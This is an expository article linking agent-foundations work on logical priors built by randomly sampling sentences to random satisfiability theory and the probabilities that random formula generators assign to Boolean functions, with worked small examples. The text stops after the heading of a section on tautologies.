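# What random satisfiability phase transitions reveal about priors generated by sampling formulas

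## Logical worlds, priors over them, and random formulas

A prior over logical sentences assigns probabilities to logical and mathematical claims before a reasoner tries to prove or refute them. One way to build such a prior is to draw sentences at random and keep each one unless it contradicts those already kept. The probability of a claim is the chance that it ends up among the kept sentences. The idea comes from agent foundations, a branch of AI alignment theory that studies how an ideal but limited reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions.

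A separate field, the theory of random satisfiability, studies large collections of randomly drawn logical constraints. Its researchers, who come from combinatorics, computer science and statistical physics, ask how many constraints one can draw before they contradict each other, and what the solutions look like just before that point. They have found abrupt changes, called phase transitions. Both fields draw random sentences and check them for contradictions, so theorems about random constraints should bear on the beliefs that a sentence-drawing procedure produces. No published work appears to connect the two.

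### Uncertainty about logical claims

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) observes that most people would give a probability of about one in ten to the claim that the 10^100th digit of π is a 7. The digit is not random, and people are uncertain about it only because nobody has the computing power to calculate it.

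Logical uncertainty differs from uncertainty about the physical world. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose program the reasoner knows. If the input depends on an unseen coin toss, the reasoner cannot work out the output just by thinking. But if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, thinking is enough.

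Standard probability theory can represent uncertainty about the coin, but it does not allow a probability of one in ten that the digit is a 7. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. In classical logic any statement implies a true one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a reasoner who is certain of the sum must also be certain of the digit. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applied to the negation forces the probability down to 0.

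The reasoner also cannot assign the intuitive probability and leave the rest of their reasoning unchanged. Bloom and Demski's *Logical Uncertainty* considers someone who gives probability 0.5 to each parity of a distant digit. One parity is false, and a false statement implies anything, including that the person will win a billion dollars. A bet on the digit then looks worth at least $500 million. To avoid this, the reasoner has to treat the false parity as an ordinary possibility until they find the contradiction.

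Agents face this kind of doubt all the time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out in its technical research agenda that an agent reasons under logical uncertainty when it works out the consequences of a plan or the effects of running a piece of software. An agent might also want to know which of two computations will finish sooner on a given dataset without running both. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) notes that even an agent that knows the exact laws and starting state of its environment may be able to infer only roughly what follows from them, because the agent is a small part of that environment. Such an agent needs starting probabilities for claims it has not yet worked out, and those probabilities are its logical prior.

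### Sentences, worlds and coherence

An atom is a claim that the logic does not break into parts, written here as p, q or r. A literal is an atom or its negation, such as p or ¬p ("not p"). A sentence is any claim built from atoms with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). Propositional logic has only these ingredients. First-order logic also has sentences about objects and their relations, with "for every" and "there exists", and mathematicians can formalise most of their work in it.

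A theory is a set of sentences. It is consistent if no contradiction follows from it, and complete if, for every sentence, either the sentence or its negation follows from it. The Peano axioms, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, are consistent but incomplete. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that some arithmetical sentences can be neither proved nor refuted from them.

A world assigns true or false to every sentence of the language, in keeping with the rules of logic. In propositional logic the values of the atoms fix everything else, so n atoms give 2^n worlds. The sentences true in a world always form a complete, consistent theory, and each complete, consistent theory picks out one world. (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and their co-authors use "world" more loosely. They include assignments that break the rules of logic, since a limited reasoner cannot immediately tell which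 ones do.)

Probabilities on sentences are coherent if they respect the logical relations between the sentences. Yuan gives three conditions, where ⊤ stands for a sentence that is always true:

- P(⊤) = 1.
- If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, P(φ) = P(ψ).
- P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ).

The familiar rules of probability follow from these conditions. Setting φ to ⊤ in the third condition gives P(ψ) + P(¬ψ) = 1. If φ implies ψ, then φ ∧ ψ is equivalent to φ, so P(ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ ∧ ¬φ), which is at least P(φ).

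Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that coherent probabilities are exactly the ones that come from a probability distribution over worlds. To get the probability of a sentence, one adds up the weights of the worlds in which it is true. With finitely many atoms the proof takes a few lines. For each world w, let D(w) be the conjunction of all the literals true in w; with three atoms it might be p ∧ ¬q ∧ r. Applying the third condition to one atom after another splits any sentence φ into pieces:

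P(φ) = sum over all worlds w of P(φ ∧ D(w)).

If φ is true in w, then φ ∧ D(w) is equivalent to D(w). If φ is false in w, then φ ∧ D(w) is a contradiction and has probability 0. So P(φ) is the sum of P(D(w)) over the worlds where φ is true. Taking φ to be ⊤ shows that the values P(D(w)) add up to 1 over all worlds. A coherent prior is therefore one that comes from a distribution over worlds. The same conclusion holds for languages with infinitely many sentences, but the argument needs more care.

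A coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms must give every theorem probability 1, however long its shortest proof, because every theorem is true in every world that satisfies the axioms. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that the output of any halting program can be proved in Peano arithmetic, so a coherent prior built on those axioms gives probability 1 to the correct output of every such program. No algorithm can compute such a prior. It assigns probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 only to sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, so it cannot express uncertainty about the distant digit of π.

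A coherent prior is still useful as a target. MIRI suggests that a limited reasoner could start with a rough approximation and refine it, treating each assignment of truth values as possible until it finds a contradiction. The one-in-ten belief about the digit would then belong to the rough stages, while the target assigns probability 0 or 1. Hahn, in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, describes a more modest version, in which a mathematician with finite memory considers only some of the sentences of the language and needs to treat two of them as equivalent only when a proof of the equivalence uses no other sentences.

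Coherence does not determine which prior to use, however, because any distribution over worlds is coherent, including one that puts all its weight on a single world.

### Random clauses

Random satisfiability theory is mostly about k-CNF formulas (for "conjunctive normal form"), which join any number of k-clauses with "and". A k-clause is an "or" of k literals on k different atoms, such as the 3-clause p ∨ ¬q ∨ r. A formula is satisfiable if it is true in at least one world, which in propositional logic means that its clauses form a consistent theory. Its density is the number of clauses divided by the number of atoms.

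Three atoms are enough to see all of this at work. They give eight worlds, and also eight different 3-clauses, one for each way of placing the negations. Each clause is false in exactly one world, the one where all three of its literals are false. Now consider this formula, whose density is 3/3 = 1:

(p ∨ q ∨ r) ∧ (p ∨ q ∨ ¬r) ∧ (¬p ∨ q ∨ r)

Each of its clauses excludes a different world, which leaves five. The atom q is true in four of them, and p and r are each true in three. If a reasoner starts with equal weight on all eight worlds and then learns the formula, the probability of q rises from 1/2 to 4/5, and the probabilities of p and r each rise from 1/2 to 3/5. If the reasoner also learns ¬p ∨ q ∨ ¬r, the last world with q false is excluded and q becomes certain, although none of the four clauses is equivalent to q by itself. Seven different clauses leave only one world, so the theory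 is complete. All eight together are contradictory, at a density of 8/3 clauses per atom.

Part of this holds for any number of atoms. A 3-clause always excludes exactly one eighth of the worlds. *Microscopic Structure of Random 3-SAT* (2026) points out that seven or fewer clauses can therefore never contradict each other, but eight can.

To make a random formula, one chooses k different atoms uniformly at random for each clause and negates each atom with probability 1/2, independently of all other choices. With three atoms and k = 3, the formula becomes contradictory at the moment when the last of the eight possible clauses comes up. If i of the eight have already appeared, the next draw is new with probability (8 − i)/8, so the average wait for a new one is 8/(8 − i) draws. Summing over i from 0 to 7 gives

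8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 21.7 draws,

a density of about 7. The standard deviation is nearly 9 draws, so on so few atoms chance largely decides when the contradiction arrives.

Large random formulas behave differently, because their typical properties can change abruptly at a particular density. This change is called a phase transition, and it becomes sharper as the number of atoms grows. The blog Windows on Theory gives the example of a block of iron, which suddenly loses its magnetism when heated to a critical temperature. Density plays the role of temperature in a random formula. The best-known phase transition occurs at the satisfiability threshold, the density at which large random formulas go from almost surely satisfiable to almost surely contradictory.

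Other transitions affect the remaining worlds while the formula is still satisfiable. *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* (2026) describes one at which the satisfying worlds form well-separated clusters and some atoms become frozen, meaning they can no longer change value freely. This transition may matter more for a theory of priors than the final contradiction, because a sampler that rejects contradictory sentences never reaches a contradiction but must pass through sets of sentences that leave fewer and fewer worlds open.

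### Drawing a world or drawing sentences

There are two natural ways to put randomness into a logical prior. The first, which gives a world-sampling prior, is to draw a whole world at random and read off which sentences are true in it. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) call it standard to define probabilities on interpretations, the mathematical structures that make sentences true or false, and then transfer them to the sentences. The simplest world-sampling prior over n atoms gives every world weight 2^(−n).

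The designer can instead sample sentences and build a world from them, as Demski proposed for first-order logic in *Logical Prior Probability*. This produces a formula-sampling prior, and the step that discards contradictory draws is its consistency filter. If the procedure is coherent, Gaifman's theorem applies, so the prior is also a distribution over worlds. The weights on those worlds result from the grammar that generates the sentences, the order in which the sentences are drawn, and what the filter rejects, rather than from a direct choice by the designer.

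The probability that a fixed sentence is true in a random world is easily confused with the probability that a random sentence is true in a fixed world. For 3-clauses on three atoms, both happen to be 7/8, because the clause p ∨ q ∨ r is true in seven of the eight worlds, and seven of the eight clauses are true in any given world.

The two numbers agree because the clauses are symmetric, and drawing sentences differently can break the agreement. Suppose the sampler draws only the atoms p, q and r, never their negations. Each atom is still true in exactly half of the worlds, but every draw is true in the world where all three atoms are true, and no draw is true in the world where all three are false. Even when the numbers agree, they measure different things. Seven out of eight random 3-clauses are true in a given world, but this is no reason to think p is more likely to be true there than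 false.

Theorems about random satisfiability mostly concern random sentences, whereas an agent wants probabilities for particular ones. A formula-sampling prior uses random sentences to assign a probability to each fixed sentence, and any bias in the result has to enter during that process. Hahn reports an early sign of such a bias in a version of Demski's procedure that favours short sentences. Even given that exactly 90% of an enormous family of otherwise unrelated claims are true, the prior still assigns roughly even odds to those with a short description.

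A random sampler may leave systematic biases in the worlds it produces, and these could matter to an agent that relies on them. A lopsided starting probability may do little harm if a modest amount of evidence corrects it, but no evidence can raise a probability of zero, as Hutter and his co-authors stress. Between these extremes, the harm depends on how the prior responds when the agent learns something new, and therefore on how the sampler distributes weight over combinations of sentences as well as single ones.

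## How a prior is built by drawing sentences at random

Demski wanted a counterpart in logic to algorithmic probability, which assigns probabilities to strings of bits. The probability of a string is the chance that a universal computer prints it when given random input, so strings with short programs get the most weight. The same prior could be applied to logic by numbering all the sentences of a language and using the nth bit to record whether the nth sentence is true. But that prior contains no information about logic, so after an agent accepts a sentence A, it would still give some probability to the negation of A.

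The mailing-list post *prior over assertions* (Demski, 2009) had already sketched a prior that weights whole theories by simplicity and discards the inconsistent ones. The post compares a set of axioms to a program with a self-destruct command, because the axioms may yield results for a long time before a contradiction invalidates all those results. The 2012 construction instead builds a theory one sentence at a time and checks each sentence as it is drawn.

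### The grammar and the filter

A probabilistic grammar generates the random sentences. It first picks the outermost element of a sentence, such as "and", "not", "for every" or a predicate, and then fills in the parts in the same way. Predicates, functions and variables have numbers, which the grammar generates digit by digit. Each of the ten digits has probability 1/11, and so does stopping, so among predicate symbols p₇ has probability 1/121 and p₄₂ has probability 1/1331.

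Demski leaves the other probabilities open. Suppose a simple propositional grammar produces an atom with probability 1/2, a negation with probability 1/4, and an "and" or an "or" with probability 1/8 each. The sentence ¬p₇ ∨ p₄₂ requires one "or", one negation and two atoms, so its probability is

1/8 × 1/4 × (1/2 × 1/121) × (1/2 × 1/1331) = 1/20,614,528.

A single draw produces the sentence p₇ with probability 1/242. We call the probability that a single draw produces a sentence S the weight of S, written G(S). Weights do not respect logic. For example, p₇ and p₇ ∧ p₇ are equivalent but have very different weights.

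The sampler turns the weights into a prior as follows:

1. Start with an empty set of sentences.
2. Draw a sentence from the grammar, independently of all earlier draws.
3. Discard it if it contradicts the sentences kept so far, taken together. Otherwise keep it.
4. Go back to step 2, without end.

The prior probability P(S) is the chance that S is eventually kept. The words "taken together" in step 3 matter because p, ¬p ∨ q and ¬q cannot all be true, even though any two of them can be.

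No algorithm can carry out step 3 in first-order logic, because no general procedure recognises every consistent set of sentences. Demski therefore treats the sampler as a definition and adds a program whose estimates approach P(S) as it searches longer for contradictions.

### Why the sampler settles every sentence

The sampler never stops, but it decides any particular sentence after finitely many draws. If a sentence S has positive weight G(S), the chance that it fails to come up in m draws is (1 − G(S))^m, which shrinks to zero as m grows, so S eventually comes up with probability 1. If S is then consistent with the kept sentences, the sampler keeps it and rejects any later sentence that contradicts it. If S is inconsistent with them, they imply ¬S, so the filter will never reject ¬S, and the sampler will keep it when it eventually comes up.

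Drawing either S or ¬S is enough to settle S, and this takes 1/(G(S) + G(¬S)) draws on average. Other sentences may settle S earlier by implying it or its negation. But in a language with infinitely many unrelated atoms, some atoms remain unsettled after any finite number of draws.

The same reasoning gives a useful rule: if S follows from kept sentences, the sampler eventually keeps S. With this rule, Demski shows that the prior meets four conditions, taken from work by the philosopher Brian Weatherson and simplified for classical logic:

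- P(A) = 0 if A is refutable.
- P(A) = 1 if A is provable.
- If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).
- P(A) + P(B) = P(A ∨ B) + P(A ∧ B).

The filter always rejects refutable sentences and never rejects provable ones, which gives the first and second conditions respectively. For the third, every run that keeps A also keeps B, so B is at least as probable as A.

If the sampler keeps A or B, it also keeps A ∨ B. If it keeps A ∨ B, it cannot keep both ¬A and ¬B, and since it settles every sentence, it must keep A or B. So P(A ∨ B) is the chance that it keeps at least one of the two. A similar argument shows that P(A ∧ B) is the chance that it keeps both. The fourth condition, P(A ∨ B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A ∧ B), then follows by inclusion-exclusion.

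Together the four conditions amount to coherence. For instance, if A is φ ∧ ψ and B is φ ∧ ¬ψ, the fourth condition becomes the addition rule in Yuan's definition. There is also a shorter proof that the prior is coherent. With probability 1 the kept sentences form a complete, consistent theory, so the sampler indirectly draws a world at random.

### A floor under every consistent sentence

The prior also gives every consistent sentence at least its own weight. If S is consistent and comes up on the first draw, the sampler keeps it, because there is nothing yet for it to contradict. This happens with probability G(S), so

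P(S) ≥ G(S).

The true probability is usually higher, because many other first draws also lead to S. Adding up the weights of all consistent sentences that imply S gives a better lower bound. Applying the original bound to ¬S shows that P(S) is at most 1 − G(¬S) if ¬S is consistent. A sentence that can be neither proved nor refuted therefore never gets probability 0 or 1.

The argument extends to finite theories. If n different sentences are jointly consistent, the chance that they are the first n draws in a given order is the product of their weights. There are n! orders, so the probability of the theory is at least n! times that product. This lower bound may be extremely small for long theories made of long sentences, but it is always positive.

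### A pool of five sentences

The sampler's effect is easiest to see on a pool small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the pool contains p, ¬p, q, ¬q and p ∨ q, each with weight 1/5. The two atoms give four worlds: both true, only p true, only q true, and neither true.

Many draws change nothing, because the filter discards sentences that contradict the kept ones, and sentences that already follow from the kept ones exclude no further worlds. Only sentences that are consistent with the kept ones but not yet implied by them affect the outcome. Because all the weights are equal, each of these is equally likely to be drawn next.

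If the first sentence is p, then p ∨ q follows and ¬p is ruled out. The next sentence that matters is equally likely to be q or ¬q, so the world where both p and q are true and the world where only p is true each get probability 1/2. If the first sentence is q, the same holds with p and q swapped.

If the first sentence is ¬p, three sentences still matter: q, ¬q and p ∨ q. Drawing either q or p ∨ q leads to the world "only q", because ¬p and p ∨ q together imply q. "Only q" therefore has probability 2/3, and "neither" has probability 1/3. Similarly, starting with ¬q gives "only p" probability 2/3 and "neither" 1/3.

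If the first sentence is p ∨ q, the other four are all still possible, each with probability 1/4. Drawing ¬p next forces q to be true, and drawing ¬q forces p to be true. Drawing either p or q leaves the other atom equally likely to be true or false. The world "both" therefore gets probability 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/4. The world "only p" gets 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/8, and so does "only q".

| First sentence | Both true | Only p | Only q | Neither |
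|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| q | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| ¬p | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| ¬q | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| p ∨ q | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| Average | 30/120 | 37/120 | 37/120 | 16/120 |

The probability of p is 30/120 + 37/120 = 67/120, or about 0.56, and q has the same probability. Without p ∨ q in the pool, each of the four worlds would have probability 30/120 and each atom would have probability 1/2. Adding p ∨ q moves 14/120 of the probability from the world where neither atom is true to the two worlds where exactly one is true. The world where both are true gains nothing, because p ∨ q can force an atom to be true only when the other atom is already false.

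The change occurs because the pool contains p ∨ q but not the corresponding clauses with negated atoms. Nothing about p or q justifies it. If the designer added p ∨ ¬q, ¬p ∨ q and ¬p ∨ ¬q with the same weight, the pool would have sign-flip symmetry, and each world would again have probability 1/4.

### Variants of the construction

In Hahn's version for a mathematician with finite memory, a sentence of length n has a weight proportional to 2^(−n). The sampler also skips any sentence that already follows from those it has kept, and halts when nothing is left to draw.

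Skipping redundant sentences does not change the prior, because a redundant sentence excludes no worlds and skipping it leaves the relative chances of the informative sentences the same. Skipping does make the procedure finite, since every informative sentence excludes at least one world. With four worlds, the sampler keeps at most three sentences, as it does when it draws p ∨ q, then p, then q.

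Garrabrant and colleagues draw programs instead of sentences. Their procedure starts from a theory such as the Peano axioms and feeds random bits to a universal computer, whose output it reads as a list of sentences. If the list is consistent with everything kept so far, the procedure adds all of it. If not, it discards the whole list, even when only one sentence causes the inconsistency. A sentence consistent with the starting theory has probability at least 2^(−L), where L is the length of any program that prints only that sentence.

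A finite list has the same effect as a single sentence that joins its members with "and", so drawing lists makes no difference by itself. But using programs makes weight depend on the length of the program rather than the sentence, so a conjunction of a million atoms can have a large weight if a short program prints it. A program can also print an infinite list, such as all the instances of an axiom schema, and the procedure can accept the list in one step. Demski's sampler can do that only when a single sentence implies the whole list.

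Kosoy's *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with a scheme that tosses a fair coin for every sentence to decide whether it is true, then conditions on there being no contradiction of length up to some bound D. A sentence longer than D keeps probability 1/2, since no contradiction that short can involve it. A provable sentence gets probability 1 once D is large enough.

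This is like tossing all the coins, checking for short contradictions, and tossing them all again if there is one. Demski's sampler discards only the sentence that causes a contradiction and keeps its earlier choices. The difference shows up in the five-sentence pool, where the five coins have 32 possible outcomes and only four are consistent, one for each world. These four are equally likely, so each world has probability 1/4 and p has probability 1/2. For any finite pool that includes all the atoms, an unlimited consistency check gives the uniform prior over worlds, whatever other sentences the pool contains.

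If the pool leaves out some atoms, the result depends on which sentences it includes. With coins for p and p ∧ q only, there are three consistent outcomes. The sentence p is true in two of them, so its probability is 2/3. Adding a coin for q brings that probability back to 1/2.

In first-order logic there are always more sentences to add, and the probabilities may never settle as D grows. In the comments on *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction*, a participant who is evidently Demski gives an argument for this. Take an undecided sentence X with probability 1/2 and a sentence Y that no earlier contradiction has involved. If X is false, Y and "Y implies X" cannot both be true, which excludes one of the four ways their coins can land. If X is true, these sentences exclude nothing. The probability of X rises to

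(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4) = 4/7.

Because there are infinitely many choices of Y, such a push could happen again and again. The reply in the thread is that if no axiom constrains X, then X and ¬X are at least approximately symmetric at every bound, so the probability should stay at 1/2. Neither side has a proof. The reply is persuasive for unconstrained atoms, but it gives no reason to expect convergence for other undecided sentences. Demski's sampler avoids the problem because once its draws settle X, later draws cannot change it.

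Another commenter in the thread guarantees convergence by going through the sentences in a fixed order. A coin toss makes each sentence true or false, and when a contradiction appears, the procedure reverses the truth value of the latest sentence involved in it. The order affects the prior. If p and q come before p ∨ q, all four worlds get probability 1/4. If p ∨ q comes first, it is false half the time, so "neither" gets 1/2. When it is true, p is tossed next, so "only q" gets 1/4 and the other two worlds get 1/8 each.

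The discussion of *Results from MIRI's December Workshop* includes a mixed scheme. The sampler draws sentences as in Demski's proposal, then at some point, probably a random one, switches to choosing a random model of the sentences it has kept. In the five-sentence pool, drawing one sentence and then picking uniformly among the remaining worlds gives probability 32/120 to each world with a true atom and 24/120 to "neither".

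| Sampler | Both true | Only p | Only q | Neither | Probability of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random world, no draws | 30/120 | 30/120 | 30/120 | 30/120 | 60/120 |
| Coins for all five sentences | 30/120 | 30/120 | 30/120 | 30/120 | 60/120 |
| One draw, then a random world | 32/120 | 32/120 | 32/120 | 24/120 | 64/120 |
| Draws without end | 30/120 | 37/120 | 37/120 | 16/120 | 67/120 |

### Choices that shape the prior

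The variants differ in the weights, the number of draws, the filter, how the sampler completes an unfinished theory, and how the agent updates.

Sentences in an infinite language cannot all have the same positive weight, because infinitely many equal positive numbers cannot add up to 1. One commenter on the workshop post suggested using equal weights for a finite pool, where they are possible, arguing that the preference for short sentences only keeps infinite sums finite. Someone replied that without this preference the prior no longer favours simple theories, which is much of the reason for building it this way.

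The choice matters even with two atoms. If length is the number of symbols, p has weight 1/2, ¬p has 1/4 and p ∨ q has 1/8, before rescaling. These weights raise the probability of p from 0.56 to about 0.68, mostly because a negation takes an extra symbol. Hahn's example avoids this by assuming a measure of length that gives a sentence and its negation the same weight.

The number of draws determines how far the pool's bias can build up. A single draw raises p from 60/120 to 64/120, and unlimited draws raise it to 67/120. The prior also depends on what the filter discards after a contradiction and which contradictions it detects. *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior by Sam Eisenstat that draws sentences much as Demski's does but rejects only those that contradict earlier ones by the rules of propositional logic. This filter can miss contradictions that depend on the meaning of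 "for every" and "there exists".

A sampler that stops early leaves some sentences undecided, so the designer needs a rule for completing the theory. With only a few atoms, the designer can choose uniformly among the remaining worlds, but first-order logic has no equally obvious rule. *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* proposes choosing the probabilities that score best if an adversary picks the model. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* points out that choosing a random complete extension of a theory is equivalent to choosing a coherent prior. With few draws, the completion rule determines most of the agent's beliefs.

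Updating depends on the joint probabilities of sentences. In the five-sentence pool, learning q lowers the probability of p from 67/120 (about 0.56) to 30/67 (about 0.45), although no sentence in the pool says that p and q exclude each other. Learning ¬q instead raises it to 37/53 (about 0.70).

There are also two ways to give the sampler information. If the agent learns p ∨ q, ordinary conditioning discards the world where neither p nor q is true and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so the probability of p becomes 67/104, or about 0.644. Alternatively, the designer could place p ∨ q among the kept sentences before the first draw. Then p has probability 1/4 + 3/8 = 0.625, by the last branch of the calculation above. The results differ because conditioning also counts the runs in which p or q came up first and p ∨ q followed from it. One of the workshop's participants said that a prior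 should support ordinary conditioning: "we want conditioning to be conditioning".

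## What a single randomly drawn formula says

The first informative sentence the sampler draws permanently excludes some worlds. Which worlds it excludes depends only on its meaning. With n atoms, the meaning of a propositional sentence is a Boolean function, a rule that gives true or false for each of the 2^n worlds. There are 2^(2^n) such functions, which is 4 for one atom, 16 for two and 256 for three. Many sentences express the same function, so a function's weight under a grammar is the total weight of the sentences that express it.

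### Random and/or formulas

The best-studied generators produce and/or trees. Each leaf is a literal (an atom or its negation), and each branching point is an "and" or an "or" that joins two smaller formulas. Although negation appears only on atoms, these trees can express every Boolean function.

*And/or tree probabilities of Boolean functions* (Gardy and Woods, 2005) describes a version much like Demski's grammar. It starts with a coin toss. On heads, the formula is one of the 2n literals, all equally likely. On tails, a second toss chooses "and" or "or", and the same procedure then builds each of the two parts. The process ends with probability 1.

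With a single atom p, the probabilities are easy to find. The four functions are p, ¬p, True (true in every world) and False. By symmetry p and ¬p have the same probability x, and the two constants have the same probability t, so x + t = 1/2. A formula expresses p if it is the literal p, which has probability 1/4, or if its two parts combine to give p. An "and" gives p when both parts express p, or when one expresses p and the other True, which has probability x² + 2xt. An "or" gives p with the same probability, with False in place of True. So

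x = 1/4 + 1/2 × (x² + 2xt).

Putting t = 1/2 − x gives x² + x = 1/2, so x ≈ 0.366 and t ≈ 0.134.

A second generator picks uniformly among all and/or trees with a given number of leaves. Lefmann and Savický showed in 1997 that as this number grows, the probability of each function approaches a positive limit. With one atom, the limit is about 0.211 for p and 0.289 for True. Long formulas from this generator express True more often than formulas from the coin-flip grammar do, and Gardy and Woods prove that this holds for any number of atoms.

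*And/Or trees revisited* (Chauvin, Flajolet and colleagues, 2003) computes the limits for all 256 functions of three atoms. The table compares them with the coin-flip grammar and with a uniform choice among the functions.

| Meaning | Functions | Coin-flip grammar | Very long formulas | Uniform over functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or False | 2 | 12.8% | 33.0% | 0.8% |
| A literal | 6 | 59.6% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
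| "And" or "or" of two literals | 24 | 18.6% | 23.9% | 9.4% |
| "And" or "or" of three literals | 16 | 4.5% | 12.3% | 6.3% |
| Like p ∧ (q ∨ r) | 48 | 3.9% | 10.1% | 18.8% |
| All others | 160 | 0.5% | 1.9% | 62.5% |

Both generators strongly favour functions with short formulas, and how much a function rules out cannot explain this preference. The literal p and the exclusive or of p, q and r, which is true when an odd number of the three atoms are true, are each true in four of the eight worlds. But among very long formulas, p has probability 0.0314 and the exclusive or about 0.00000008, so p is nearly 400,000 times as likely.

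### Probability and the shortest formula

Let L(f) be the number of leaves in the smallest and/or tree that expresses f. For the coin-flip grammar, a lower bound on the probability of f takes only a few lines. A tree with L leaves has L − 1 branching points. Each branching point needs two particular coin tosses, with probability 1/4, and each leaf needs one toss and one particular literal, with probability 1/(4n). The probability of drawing exactly this tree is therefore

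(1/4)^(L−1) × (1/(4n))^L = 4/(16n)^L.

Every function except a literal has several smallest trees. In a smallest tree, the two parts under any branching point express different functions, since otherwise one of them would be redundant. Swapping the two parts gives a different tree with the same meaning. With L − 1 branching points, there are at least 2^(L−1) smallest trees, so the probability of f is at least

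2^(L−1) × 4/(16n)^L = 2/(8n)^L.

Every consistent sentence that means f, however long-winded, therefore has at least this prior probability.

For very long formulas, Lefmann and Savický proved that the limiting probability P(f) satisfies

1/4 × (1/(8n))^(L(f)+1) ≤ P(f) ≤ (1 + O(1/n)) × e^(−c·L(f)/n²),

where c is a positive constant and O(1/n) is an error at most proportional to 1/n. The n² in the upper bound is an improvement by Chauvin and colleagues on the original n³. The two sides are still far apart. The upper bound says little until L(f) is well above n², while the lower bound shrinks by a factor of 8n with every extra leaf.

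For a fixed function and a growing number of atoms, mathematicians know the rate much more precisely. Kozik showed that P(f) is of order 1/n^(L(f)+1), meaning that it lies between two positive multiples of that quantity. The multiples depend on f. Daxner, Genitrini and colleagues (2014), in *The Relation Between Tree Size Complexity and Probability for Boolean Functions*, proved a similar law for trees in which an "and" or "or" can join any number of parts and the size of a tree counts every node, connectives included. In their model P(f) is of order 1/n^L(f), where L(f) is now the number of nodes in the smallest tree. (They set it to 0 for the constants and 2 for literals.)

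The length of the shortest formula for f still matters when the drawn formula is enormous, because a typical long formula for f consists of a smallest tree for f with one huge redundant piece attached. Attaching a tautology with "and", or a contradiction with "or", does not change the function.

In Daxner and colleagues' model with many atoms, each additional node multiplies the number of possible trees by about 2n, because it could be a leaf carrying any of the 2n literals. Reserving L nodes for one particular smallest tree therefore divides the number of possibilities by about (2n)^L. The remaining nodes must form a tautology or a contradiction, which in this model happens with a probability that stays above a positive constant.

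Take p ∧ q, whose smallest tree has three nodes and can be written in two orders. The redundant tautology can go before, between or after the two literals. So the probability of p ∧ q is approximately

2 × 3 × P(True)/(2n)³ = 0.75 × P(True)/n³.

The exclusive or of p and q needs seven nodes, so its probability is of order 1/n⁷. With 100 atoms instead of 10, p ∧ q becomes about a thousand times less likely, and the exclusive or about ten million times less likely.

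This counting gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, Daxner and colleagues strip redundant tautologies and contradictions from any tree for f until none is left. This leaves either a smallest tree or a larger one that the method cannot reduce further, and they show that the larger ones contribute a vanishing share. In Kozik's binary trees, the redundant piece is constant with probability only about 1/n, which accounts for the extra 1 in the exponent.

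### Generators with other biases

These generators favor short formulas, but other ways of drawing formulas do not. In *The Boolean Functions Computed by Random Boolean Formulas*, Brodsky and Pippenger study growth processes, which start with a simple set of formulas, such as the atoms, their negations and the two constants. Each stage joins several independent formulas from the previous stage with the same fixed connective.

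Savický proved in 1990 that with this starting set the distribution approaches the uniform one over all 2^(2^n) functions if the connective is balanced and nonlinear. Balanced means true for exactly half of its input combinations, and nonlinear means it is not an exclusive or of some of its inputs or the negation of one. The majority function on three inputs meets both conditions. With three atoms, the three-way exclusive or then has probability 1/256, the same as True and about 48,000 times the exclusive or's probability among long and/or formulas.

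Other growth processes end up far from uniform. A process with a linear connective can produce only linear functions. Valiant's 1984 process puts all the probability on a single function, which is true when at least half of the atoms are true.

A small calculation shows why the connective matters so much. Pick two worlds and let d be the probability that a random formula has different truth values in them. First consider a balanced and/or tree, in which every leaf is at the same depth and each connective is "and" or "or" with equal chance. Moving from one world to the other flips the truth value of each part independently with probability d. If exactly one of the two parts flips, the whole formula changes half the time, and the same is true if both flip. So one more level turns d into

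1/2 × 2d(1 − d) + 1/2 × d² = d − d²/2.

This is always smaller than d, and repeating the step drives it to zero. Eventually the formula has the same value in every world, so it is a tautology or a contradiction.

Now join three parts by majority. One or two flips change the majority half the time, and three flips always change it. The new value is

1/2 × 3d(1 − d) + d³,

which moves towards 1/2 from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. At d = 1/2 the formula's values in the two worlds are as unrelated as two coin tosses. Savický's theorem extends this from pairs of worlds to whole functions. The calculation also shows why the constants belong in the starting set. Without them, two exactly opposite worlds start at d = 1 and stay there.

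The shape of the tree matters even when the connectives stay the same. Broutin and Mailler (2015) prove in *And/Or trees* that random and/or trees express only True or False in the limit exactly when the distance from the root to the nearest leaf grows without bound. Balanced trees and random binary search trees both behave this way. Trees with one long path from which small subtrees hang follow Kozik's law instead. In one family of random trees with a parameter from 0 to 1, the value 0 gives binary search trees, and every positive value gives trees that follow Kozik's law.

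Demski's grammar stops with a fixed probability at each step, so it resembles the coin-flip process and favours short formulas. But a bias in single draws does not always affect the finished prior. And/or trees have sign-flip symmetry for every atom, so negating the atoms on which any two worlds differ swaps those worlds and leaves all the weights unchanged. A sampler that keeps drawing and/or trees indefinitely therefore reaches each world with probability 2^(−n), even though its first draw is far more likely to be equivalent to p than to a three-way exclusive or. The preference for short formulas can affect the worlds only when something breaks the symmetry, such as a grammar that makes ¬p rarer than p, or an axiom added before the first draw.

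### How often a draw is a tautology

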